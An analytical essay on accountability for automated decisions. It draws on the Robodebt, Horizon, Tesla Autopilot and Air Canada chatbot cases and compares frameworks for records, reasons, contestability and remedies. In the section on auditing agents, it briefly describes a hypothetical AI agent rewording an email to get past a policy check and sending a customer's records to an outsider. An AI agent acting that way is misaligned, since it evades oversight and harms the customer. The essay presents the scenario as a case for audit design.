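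The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, struck down the use of income averaging in numerous cases while the Robodebt scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, and each one settled only one person's debt. Human Services could have appealed and obtained a published ruling, but it let the decisions stand and went on averaging other people's incomes.

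The scheme ended after people took the government to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaging had not been a lawful basis for her debt and announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. By then it had claimed money from more than 400,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

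The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its central finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The process was slower still for individual officials and politicians. In March 2026, more than 11 years after the first legal advice, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

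Because the rule was clear, critics could explain its flaw in a sentence, and the Federal Court had no technical dispute to settle. But understanding the rule didn't give anyone the power to stop it. The advice that could have stopped it was in a government file, and the people affected didn't know the advice existed.

### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who manage most branches, had to make up the difference if they had less cash than Horizon showed. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it accused many sub-postmasters of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, hundreds were wrongfully convicted of stealing, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims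 by end of the year*.

Horizon had extensive formal oversight. Fujitsu stored detailed transaction records with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that can reveal later changes. The Post Office sent auditors to its branches. Its outside accountants, Ernst & Young, reviewed some of the controls on Fujitsu's systems and recommended in 2011 that Fujitsu tighten its staff's access.

None of this helped a sub-postmaster if an entry was wrong from the start. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, took in £8,000 in cash, and a bug made Horizon record the delivery four times. The system expected £32,000 and showed £24,000 as missing. Fujitsu later found 112 such duplicates over five years. The log could still have had perfect integrity. The branch auditors would have counted the cash, compared it with Horizon's figure and reported a shortfall. Power warned about this kind of orderly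 but uninformative check.

Investigating a shortfall properly required Fujitsu's records. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract limited how many it could get each year without paying extra. Sub-postmasters had only the reports from their own terminals, which couldn't show whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Even the extracts could be misleading. At the Lepton branch in 2012, Horizon automatically reversed part of a transaction after losing its connection, but the standard extract did not make clear that the system, not the sub-postmaster, had done it.

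English law made the imbalance worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed the section, the courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the burden therefore falls on the party challenging the evidence, who is often the one least familiar with the technology.

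In a Horizon prosecution, the Post Office produced the system's figures and the court presumed they were right. The defendant needed signs of a fault to rebut them, but the best evidence was in Fujitsu's transaction records and its log of known errors. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for fuller disclosure about Horizon. The court refused, partly because she had not shown a fault, which she couldn't do without the records. A jury convicted her.

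The presumption was not the only cause. People at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about bugs that defendants never heard of, and no rule of evidence can guarantee that witnesses are candid. But the presumption left the Post Office better off not looking for faults, while a prosecutor who had to show that Horizon was reliable would have had a reason to look for them.

The sub-postmasters got a thorough examination of Horizon when 555 people sued together. The High Court's December judgment, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), found that bugs, errors and defects in the system had created false shortfalls many times. It also found that the original version was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The case lasted several years and needed outside funding, expert witnesses and court orders for documents. Stored records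 that had helped to convict people helped to clear them once the claimants' expert could read those records together with Fujitsu's error logs.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. A public inquiry published the first volume of its report, on compensation and the harm people suffered, in July 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), a dashboard last updated in October 2026, tracks the government's response to the inquiry's recommendations. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the compensation schemes by the end of the year and called on Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment.

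The presumption remains in force, although most of the convictions no longer stand. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026, almost a year after the call for views closed, several members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption. Under their amendment, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the official record, shows that they withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

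The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft in May for ministers to discuss with the same peers. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), show that it also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The concern is fair because many prosecutions now involve phone records, emails or camera footage, but the peers' amendment would have required proof only when someone had a reasonable basis for a challenge.

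The draft rules would promote compliance with existing legislation on hearsay and machine evidence, so they would keep the presumption that computers are reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, told the Lords that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of that presumption. Hansard records that Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system. Changing the presumption would not fully solve that problem, because a defendant who can't see the records may be unable to mount even a reasonable challenge.

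Lord Beamish told the Lords about Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon and ran from floppy disks on individual computers. When he first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. The first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal by March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

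### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing next to the parked vehicle.

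Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so encouraged drivers to rely on it too much, according to a summary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted that he was distracted and had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

Both sides needed to know what Autopilot had detected before the crash. The car had recorded this, and within minutes of the collision it sent a bundle of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. But when the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla told them it didn't exist. The plaintiffs obtained access to the car's Autopilot computer, and their specialist recovered traces of the deleted bundle, including evidence that Tesla had received it.

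Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. But in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

Traceability was technically good, since the car kept a detailed record and sent it somewhere safe. But Tesla, the defendant, held the record, and the plaintiffs could prove that it existed only because deleting a file often leaves traces in a computer's memory. They also needed the wrecked car's computer, unusual expertise and enough money to keep going for years after Tesla's denial, so someone whose car had only minor damage would probably have given up.

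In August 2025 the jury found McGee mostly responsible for the crash and Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The article describes the result as a departure from earlier cases, in which Tesla had succeeded in blaming drivers entirely.

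Juries don't give reasons, so it is hard to say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict. Tesla thought it contributed a lot. In its request to overturn the verdict, the company called the evidence that it had hidden or lost data "highly prejudicial but irrelevant" (Fortune, 2025). If Tesla is right, the jury punished it partly for how it had handled the record, which would give other carmakers a strong reason to look harder for their data.

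The jurors had to decide whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on a road of that kind, and whether it had warned them adequately. People at Tesla made those choices, and a jury can assess them without understanding the neural networks that process the car's camera images or knowing why the software did or didn't react to a particular object. This fits Kroll's view that responsibility lies with those who design a system and put it to use.

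The trial judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, filed a brief supporting Tesla. So did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt nonstandard features, and that the punitive damages are excessive. Neither argument depends on the missing data, so the appeals court could throw out or reduce the award even if it accepts everything the plaintiffs said about Tesla's records.

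### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. This was wrong, and according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within days and didn't get it.

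In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

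Nobody examined the model, and Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal relied on a general description of how chatbots work. The tribunal also had no audit and no log from the airline. The record of what the chatbot had said was a screenshot Moffatt had kept. An Air Canada representative had also admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract but didn't produce them, so the tribunal rejected that defence. The airline also didn't say what the bereavement fare would have been, although it was in the best position to know. The tribunal inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 for each flight.

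The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Its decision gives its reasons and figures, so Moffatt could have checked the sums with a calculator and found two errors. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal put the total at C$1,630.36. The reduced fare for the first flight, with taxes and charges, comes to C$464.23, but the tribunal put it at C$474.23. Each error reduced the damages by C$10, so on the tribunal's own reasoning Moffatt should have received C$670.88 in damages.

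The case seems to show that accountability is possible without interpretability or auditability, and with hardly any traceability. Every part of Bovens's accountability relation was present, and the process took about 15 months from the booking. The sub-postmasters waited up to two decades, even though the system they faced had audits and extensive stored records.

But the chatbot's error was visible in what it said. Anyone could compare its answer with the airline's policy and see the conflict, and the harm was the difference between two fares. A screenshot might also have been enough for the applicant whom the lender refused if the lender's chatbot had promised her a loan, but a screenshot of her refusal would not show that the model had counted another woman's arrears.

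Moffatt also needed a record of the conversation. Without the screenshot, the case would have depended on the airline's log or its willingness to admit what the chatbot had said. People don't usually take screenshots of their conversations with customer service, so a rule that relies on them to do so would leave out most people who get bad advice.

Another objection is that the tribunal was too quick to find carelessness. It didn't ask how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and even a thoroughly tested chatbot can give an occasional wrong answer. But Air Canada could have brought evidence of its testing and chose not to. An audit would have been most useful here to the airline, as proof that it had taken care.

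Hedley's message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), written days after the decision, calls the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial. Business Law Today also points out that this wasn't a court decision. Other judges are free to reason differently. The case also did not establish how many other customers had received the same advice. The airline said in an email that it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the tribunal did not order the update or check whether it had been made. If the wrong answer reached thousands of people, one refund would be a modest form of accountability.

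### Who bore the cost of missing information

The cases differed in who suffered when information was missing. Robodebt treated people as debtors if they couldn't find their payslips. Horizon defendants who couldn't obtain Fujitsu's records faced a court that presumed the system was right. In Florida and British Columbia, a company could lose because it failed to produce the information. These rules about proof may have affected the outcomes as much as the software's design, but the cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

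The four cases are illustrations, chosen because they are well documented and combine the properties differently. They cannot show how common each kind of failure is. All four eventually reached a forum, but when a person never learns that software made a mistake, there is no judgment to study. The sample therefore probably makes accountability look more likely than it is.

| Case | Which properties held | Who controlled the information | Forum and date | Consequence |
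|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Interpretability; an outside investigation that left out legality | Departments held the legal advice; people had to find their own payslips | Tribunal, in single cases; Federal Court, November 2019; Royal Commission, July 2023 | End of debts based on averaging alone; refunds and compensation |
| Horizon | Partial traceability; audits that relied on Horizon's figures | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request | High Court, December 2019; Court of Appeal, April 2021; Parliament, 2024 | Quashed convictions; compensation still incomplete in June 2026 |
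| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Traceability, until Tesla denied having the data | Tesla, until a specialist recovered traces from the car | Federal jury, August 2025 | $243 million award, under appeal; sanctions |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Almost none; one screenshot of the chatbot's answer | Air Canada, apart from Moffatt's screenshot and emails | Small-claims tribunal, February 2024 | C$812.02 |

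## What would a combined notion have to add?

Suppose the lender has an auditable system, an accurate log and a model that anyone can read. In January an outside firm tested scorecard 3.1 and found that it met the four-fifths rule. In March scorecard 3.2 gave the applicant 10 points, and the log recorded that her application was refused. She asked for an explanation in October, so an employee entered her details into scorecard 3.3, the version then in use, and sent her an account of the result. The audit report, the log entry and the explanation are all accurate, but each concerns a different scorecard. None of them identifies who must answer for the refusal or sets out what happens if it was a mistake.

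*Algorithmic Decision Systems in the Health and Justice Sectors* describes certification and explanation as complementary ways to strengthen European law. They complement each other only if both apply to the same version of the same system. Researchers have proposed several broader notions that would connect this evidence. Most also include something that interpretability, auditability and traceability lack, such as a reason for the decision or a way to object to it.

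### Records of the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that organisations make the whole process of automated decision-making reviewable. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies made their decisions, and generally not whether those decisions were right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and made the decision personally. A court can check much of this without understanding a model, by looking at which inputs its designers chose and what data it received about the person.

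The organisation would keep records at four stages.

| Stage | Steps | What the lender might record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Why it wanted to predict default, and what it checked before buying |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which borrowers the data left out, and how the provider measured fairness |
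| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The applicant's data, what the officer did, and the letter she received |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the lender changed, and what it told outsiders |

Records of decision-making have to show what people did, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. If a rule requires an officer to review every refusal, the record must still show that she reviewed the one in question. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff don't think to record something that a reviewer will need. But recording everything can overwhelm the reviewer, so they want information that is relevant to whoever will ask for it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

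The organisation applies these tests itself, which is a weakness. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its waivers could decide they are irrelevant. The framework also doesn't prescribe formats for the records, and Cobbe and colleagues accept that transparency has limited effect without separate mechanisms to hold organisations to account.

The principle of traceability in Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) covers more than the ability to reconstruct events. It requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. The lender could have a full file for each of the four stages without anything connecting the pass mark of 50 to an aim, such as keeping defaults below 5%. Kroll's principle requires that connection, which lets a reviewer test whether the lender is meeting its aim and whether a pass mark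 of 45 might serve it equally well.

### Reasons and the chance to challenge them

According to Brandes's summary, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue in *Beyond explainability* that explainability isn't enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. Henin also worked on the algorithm that allocates donor hearts in France. With a system of that kind, a doctor might understand exactly how the algorithm ranked two patients and still want to know why urgency should outweigh waiting time (justifiability) and whom to tell if a patient's data are wrong (contestability).

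People can also contest a system before it makes any decisions. Alfrink and co-authors define contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during design. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* lists the features they look for, including built-in safeguards, ways to request human review, and tools for affected people or third parties to scrutinise the system. In the lender's case, the applicant can dispute only her own 10 points. A consumer group consulted during the design could have disputed the 40 points for a clean record on behalf of everyone whose record might contain someone else's debts.

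Legislation gives little help in building such features. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) observes that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act can be read as providing explanations so that people can contest decisions, but that neither includes guidelines for turning this into system requirements. Tajouri and colleagues similarly find that the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a justification, and that the AI Act uses the language of accountability but not the word "justification". A company that builds only what these laws spell out might therefore explain its decisions reasonably well but have no office that accepts objections.

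### A verdict on what an agent did

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor should be able to conclude after an AI agent has acted. A defensible verdict has five parts, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). For an agent that emails a customer's records to an outsider, the parts would be:

- *s*, the action: the email, with its recipient and contents.
- *c*, the context: a policy check blocked an earlier version, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the new version.
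- *ν*, the result: whether the email complied with a stated policy or violated it.
- *r*, the responsible component or chain: for example, a user instructed an agent, which called a tool, which called an outside service.
- *σ*, the protection of the evidence: for example, a hash chain or a digital signature.

The context is easy to lose. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from one that the agent reworded to get past the check. Nian and colleagues argue that all five parts are necessary because each can be missing while the other four are present. They reject other possible additions, such as privacy, which limits how an organisation may collect evidence but isn't part of the verdict, and interpretability, which they say good records of each action largely cover. That last point is fair if the dispute is about whether an agent broke a rule that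 a computer can check. But even a perfect record of a black box's inputs and outputs wouldn't tell the applicant why she was refused.

The paper's main thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. But it defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine from the record whether a system complied and who was responsible, which makes the thesis almost true by definition. The thesis is false if accountability is meant in Bovens's sense, since Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot based on a customer's screenshot. It is still a good rule of thumb for agents that move money or delete files unobserved, because nobody will have a screenshot to use as evidence.

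The verdict also stops at naming a responsible party, *r*, and *r* may be a piece of software, which a court can't question or fine. None of the five parts determines who hears the verdict or what they can do about it.

### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes works on a smaller scale, with the record of a single decision. Such a record is "sufficient" if it is true and gives its reader, together with the items it cites, enough to explain the outcome, see the limits of what it means, work through the decision again, and challenge it. These four uses lead to ten questions that the record must answer. Brandes argues for including each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking which use becomes impossible.

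| Question | A possible answer in the lender's case |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert? | The scorecard gave 10 points, so the software proposed a refusal |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | An officer can waive a refusal |
| On what material did someone decide it? | Her form and her credit bureau file |
| Who or what decided? | The credit officer, for the lender |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Refuse below 50 points unless the arrears are more than two years old; these were recent |
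| What was the outcome, and how far does it reach? | Refused, for this loan only |
| What does the outcome *not* establish? | That she is a bad risk for other loans |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The arrears are hers |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The score, yes; the officer's judgement, no |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | The lender's complaints office, then the ombudsman, for wrong data or a misapplied rule |

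The eighth answer would help the applicant most because, unlike a score or an approval ratio, it identifies the fact that is wrong.

Brandes applies the ten questions only to unsettled matters and considers an ordinary log enough for the rest. This may leave a loophole, because a lender that allowed no waivers could claim that its rule settles every application mechanically. One of Brandes's own examples suggests a reply. In it, a fixed rule flags certain changes to the registered plans of clinical trials, but the matter still counts as unsettled because people can dispute the choice of rule. On that reading, the questions would also have applied to Robodebt, where the arithmetic was mechanical but its legality was unsettled.

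Brandes separates four properties that people tend to confuse. Software can check a record's form, for example whether every field has an entry and the dates are in a possible order. Only a reader can judge its adequacy, meaning whether the answers are specific enough to use. Checking its truth requires evidence from outside the record. The merits concern whether the decision was right, and a sufficient record can document a bad decision. In a second version of the clinical-trial example, the rule covers only changes made after a trial began enrolling people, but the system flags a change made earlier. The record includes both dates and the rule, so a reader who applies the rule can find the mistake.

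### What happened when Brandes tested the questions

Brandes had already designed a format for such records, used it to write three fictional ones, and then made 164 copies of them, each with one defect. The format's built-in validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Extra checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so the detection rates don't predict how well the checks would work on real records.

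A more informative example is a deliberately false record about a disputed dataset label, in which Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement. The record passed every check and read well. Nothing in it could have exposed the change, but comparing it with the labelling platform's own log would have.

Real examples came from the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content and to send a version of each statement to a public database. The database listed about 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. Brandes judged that the 35 fields in its format can hold full answers to four of the ten questions (the material, the decider, the rule and the outcome) and partial answers to two. There is no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

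Brandes then examined 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms. The format has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the statements didn't explain this anywhere. Most of those 18 restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during the grading, the number rises to 24. The one remaining statement explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. In another statement, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty". In a third, the team acknowledged that it hadn't known the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

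A single "VIDE" entry shows that a compulsory field does not guarantee an answer, but the sample can't show how common such entries are. Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day, a language model did the grading, and Brandes checked it without an independent coder. The statements were also the public versions. The Act requires the notice sent to the user to explain how to seek redress, so the missing field in the database doesn't mean that users had no way to seek it. No one has tested whether people who receive a sufficient record challenge decisions more successfully.

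### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it examines | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewability (Cobbe and colleagues) | The whole process | Records of human choices, from commissioning onwards | The format, and who can demand the records |
| Traceability (*Outlining Traceability*) | A system and its history | A link from behaviour to purpose | Whether anyone has to answer |
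| Justifiability and contestability (Henin and Le Métayer) | A decision and the norm behind it | Reasons and challenge | How to show that the stated reasons are true |
| Auditability of agents (Nian and colleagues) | An action | Context, compliance and a chain of responsibility | The forum and the remedy |
| Record sufficiency (Brandes) | One decision | Reasons, limits and a route of challenge in one place | Truth, and the right to use that route |

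The proposals are compatible, so a lender could adopt all of them. To identify what would still be missing, we can use the questions Williams and colleagues ask: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and how. The proposals thoroughly cover what the lender did and the standards for judging it. They cover in less detail who answers, to whom, and with what result, even though these make accountability a relationship. Real cases have failed on both sets of questions, and six additions would address most of those failures.

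### Tying the evidence to one decision

Every decision needs an identifier that also appears on the explanation, the audit finding and the log entries. The identifier should link to a fingerprint of the exact model, instructions and settings, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Azarang cites research on the largest public registry of AI models, which found that about 41% of changes to model weights showed up in neither the name nor the documentation.

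Azarang sets four conditions for moving an AI system from testing into use. The software must be the same as in testing, and so must the full configuration. The test results must come from that configuration, and someone entitled to approve it must have done so at the right time relative to the evidence. Some settings have to differ because a live system may connect to different servers, so the organisation must declare in advance which parts have to match.

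Such an identifier would have exposed the problem in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, where the company sent CK a very good score that could hardly have been the one behind her refusal. But it helps only if outsiders can follow it. Azarang examined 15 public software projects chosen because they had adopted tools for linking releases to their origins. Seven had published only source code on the page where the link should have been, so there was no finished program to check. Of the seven others that could be assessed, five had the promised link.

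Someone other than the party being judged should also keep a record. Brandes's false record shows why, as does Tesla's denial that it had the data from its car. If carmakers had to send a safety regulator a fingerprint of crash data as soon as they received the data, Tesla could not have told the plaintiffs that none existed. A fingerprint wouldn't have helped the Horizon branch whose £8,000 delivery appeared four times, because the false entries had not been altered. That branch needed a separate record of the event, such as a courier's receipt for one delivery.

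The reasons must be given when the decision is made and refer to the rule that governs it. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a credit model that starts from 0.4, adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, subtracts 0.1 for a stable job, and refuses the loan at 0.8. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show why 0.8 is too high or why a lender may count defaults. If every Robodebt notice had needed to cite a provision allowing income averaging, officials would have had to find one or assert one that government lawyers had already doubted. Determined officials might still have asserted one, but the first person to receive a notice would then have had a specific legal claim to test.

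### Someone who answers, and someone who can make them

A named person or body has to answer for the decision. This requirement would have ruled out Air Canada's apparent argument that its chatbot was responsible for itself. It might also have helped with Robodebt, where one department had the legal advice and another ran the scheme. A body that knew it would have to defend the scheme's legality would have had more reason to ask for that advice.

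Naming the wrong person as responsible can make things worse. Kroll (2020) cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who are present only to take the blame when a system fails. A credit officer with four seconds to review each file would be in that position. The person named as responsible for a refusal should be able to reverse it, and the person named as responsible for the pass mark should be able to change it. The applicant should be able to hold the lender to account without having to work out whether the mistake began with the lender, the software company or the bureau. The lender can then pursue its suppliers.

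A combined notion would also need a forum with access to the evidence and the power to use it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats the ability to probe the logic behind a decision as what separates accountability from merely providing information. Seema Misra had a forum, but the court refused her lawyers the records that might have revealed a fault in Horizon. New York's agency had legal powers over hiring tools, but most test complaints never reached it. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies because the system was protected as an outside company's intellectual property. A public body can prevent this by buying only systems whose contracts allow inspection.

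An auditor needs a standard fixed beforehand. Kroll points out that a forum, meaning whoever holds an organisation to account, can instead judge it on the facts of the situation, without a general rule. A forum can therefore condemn a harm that nobody foresaw, which an audit can't do. However, this leaves the organisation somewhat uncertain, because it has to guess what the forum will later find acceptable.

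The last addition is a remedy. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* includes the possibility of a sanction in its definition of accountability. The remedy should be able to correct the rule as well as the individual case. Tribunals cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time while the department went on averaging other people's incomes. If a tribunal could have ordered the department to reopen every debt calculated the same way, a single decision might have ended the scheme years earlier. Such an order depends on good logs to identify the other cases.

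### The refusal with the additions in place

In March the lender refuses the applicant and records the decision under a unique identifier that links to the fingerprint of scorecard 3.2. The lender explains in its letter that her credit bureau file shows recent arrears, that its lending policy excludes people with both recent arrears and fewer than 50 points, and that it has assumed the arrears are hers. It also names the office that can reverse the refusal.

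She replies that she has never missed a payment. The lender asks the bureau, whose records show that the arrears belong to another woman with the same name but a different date of birth. An employee runs scorecard 3.2 again with the corrected file. The applicant gets 40 points for a clean record, none for income and 10 for her address, for a total of 50, and the lender approves the loan.

If the lender ignored her letter, she could go to an ombudsman with the power to see the record, question the bureau and order a new decision. The ombudsman could also order the lender to search for everyone else it had matched to a bureau file by name alone, including people who would never have suspected an error.

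A combined notion would still need the original three properties. For example, someone has to audit the approval rates to find out whether the credit officer waives refusals mostly for men. If the arrears really were the applicant's, she would be given a good reason but still be refused the loan. She might think the policy unfair, and the ombudsman might have no authority to change it.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

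The technical machinery adds little delay. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before it carried them out, and writing tamper-evident records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Writing specific reasons takes more effort. Platforms have filed billions of statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act, but if Brandes's sample is any guide, many of them consist of stock phrases.

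Lenders often already have to tell people why they were refused, so their extra work is mostly making the letter specific and linking it to the evidence. A platform that removes millions of posts can't have a person write a careful paragraph about each one. It could write full reasons only when a user objects, but reasons written after the decision would be suspect. The objection about cost therefore holds for decisions that are very numerous and individually minor, but is weak for loans, welfare debts and criminal charges.

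Privacy is harder to deal with, and some conflict between privacy and evidence will remain whatever the design. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records can expose people, particularly those already vulnerable, and may attract police or surveillance agencies. An outside record-keeper would add another copy of the applicant's debts and income. The lender could send only a digital fingerprint of the record, which would let the record-keeper prove that the record existed or had changed, but not replace it if the lender lost it. Brandes points to the Digital Services Act, under which the user receives a full statement and the public a reduced one. This limits who sees the data but not how long the organisation keeps them.

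The trade secrets objection is the weakest. The applicant needs to know which of her data affected the decision and what rule was applied, and explaining this seldom requires disclosing the source code. A court or regulator can examine the rest in confidence, as the EU's Court of Justice decided in CK's case. Companies have a better argument against publishing everything, since fraudsters could study the rules, but none of the six additions requires full publication.

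### Records written for show

More required fields also give people more places to enter boilerplate. For example, the sample records supplied with Brandes's own format covered five unrelated subjects but used the same wording in each about how to challenge a decision. Deliberate falsification is worse, and the practitioners' accounts of colleagues altering records before an audit suggest that it happens.

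Software can flag identical wording across thousands of records, but it can't tell from a single record whether the wording is boilerplate. To detect false records, an auditor can compare a random sample with evidence held elsewhere. If the auditor checks 2% of records and a lender has falsified 100 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is about 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If only one record is false, the chance is 2%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a lender that falsifies records routinely, but it does little for an applicant whose record alone is false. The objection largely stands, because the additions make a false account riskier to give without making it impossible.

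### Could liability rules do the work with less information?

A more basic objection is that this paperwork is unnecessary. Under strict liability, an organisation pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Under a reversed burden of proof, it loses unless it can show that its decision was proper. Neither rule requires the injured person to understand a model, and both put the cost on the party best able to prevent the mistake. In philosophy, *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and similarly recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes.

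This argument is strong where the harm is visible and easy to value. A passenger who paid too much because of a chatbot's mistake can show both the mistake and the price difference. If the airline always had to pay, nobody would need to ask how it had tested the chatbot, and requiring ten answers about every reply the chatbot gave would waste effort.

A refused loan is different because the applicant may not know anything went wrong. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 people a year because of mismatched files, and each loses €300 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. The total harm is €30,000, and better matching would prevent it for €10,000. If everyone claimed, the lender would pay for better matching. But if only ten people discover the mistake, strict liability costs the lender €3,000, so leaving the files as they are is cheaper. A court could multiply the damages by ten to correct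 for this, but it would have to know how many people had failed to claim.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a court still has to decide whether the refusal was wrong, which depends on the lending rule and the applicant's true data. Compensation alone also doesn't correct her credit bureau file or overturn a sub-postmaster's conviction.

The reversed burden holds up better, mainly because it still relies on information. A lender that expects to lose whenever it can't justify a refusal has a strong reason to record its rule, evidence and reasons when it makes the decision. Section 69 gave English prosecutors a similar reason to check their computers until Parliament repealed it. The reversed burden would therefore work well as one of the forum's powers, alongside the requirement to tell applicants enough to recognise a mistake. It would need a time limit, because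 otherwise a lender could lose a case for having erased an applicant's details to comply with privacy law. The simplest solution would be to make the lender keep each record until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.
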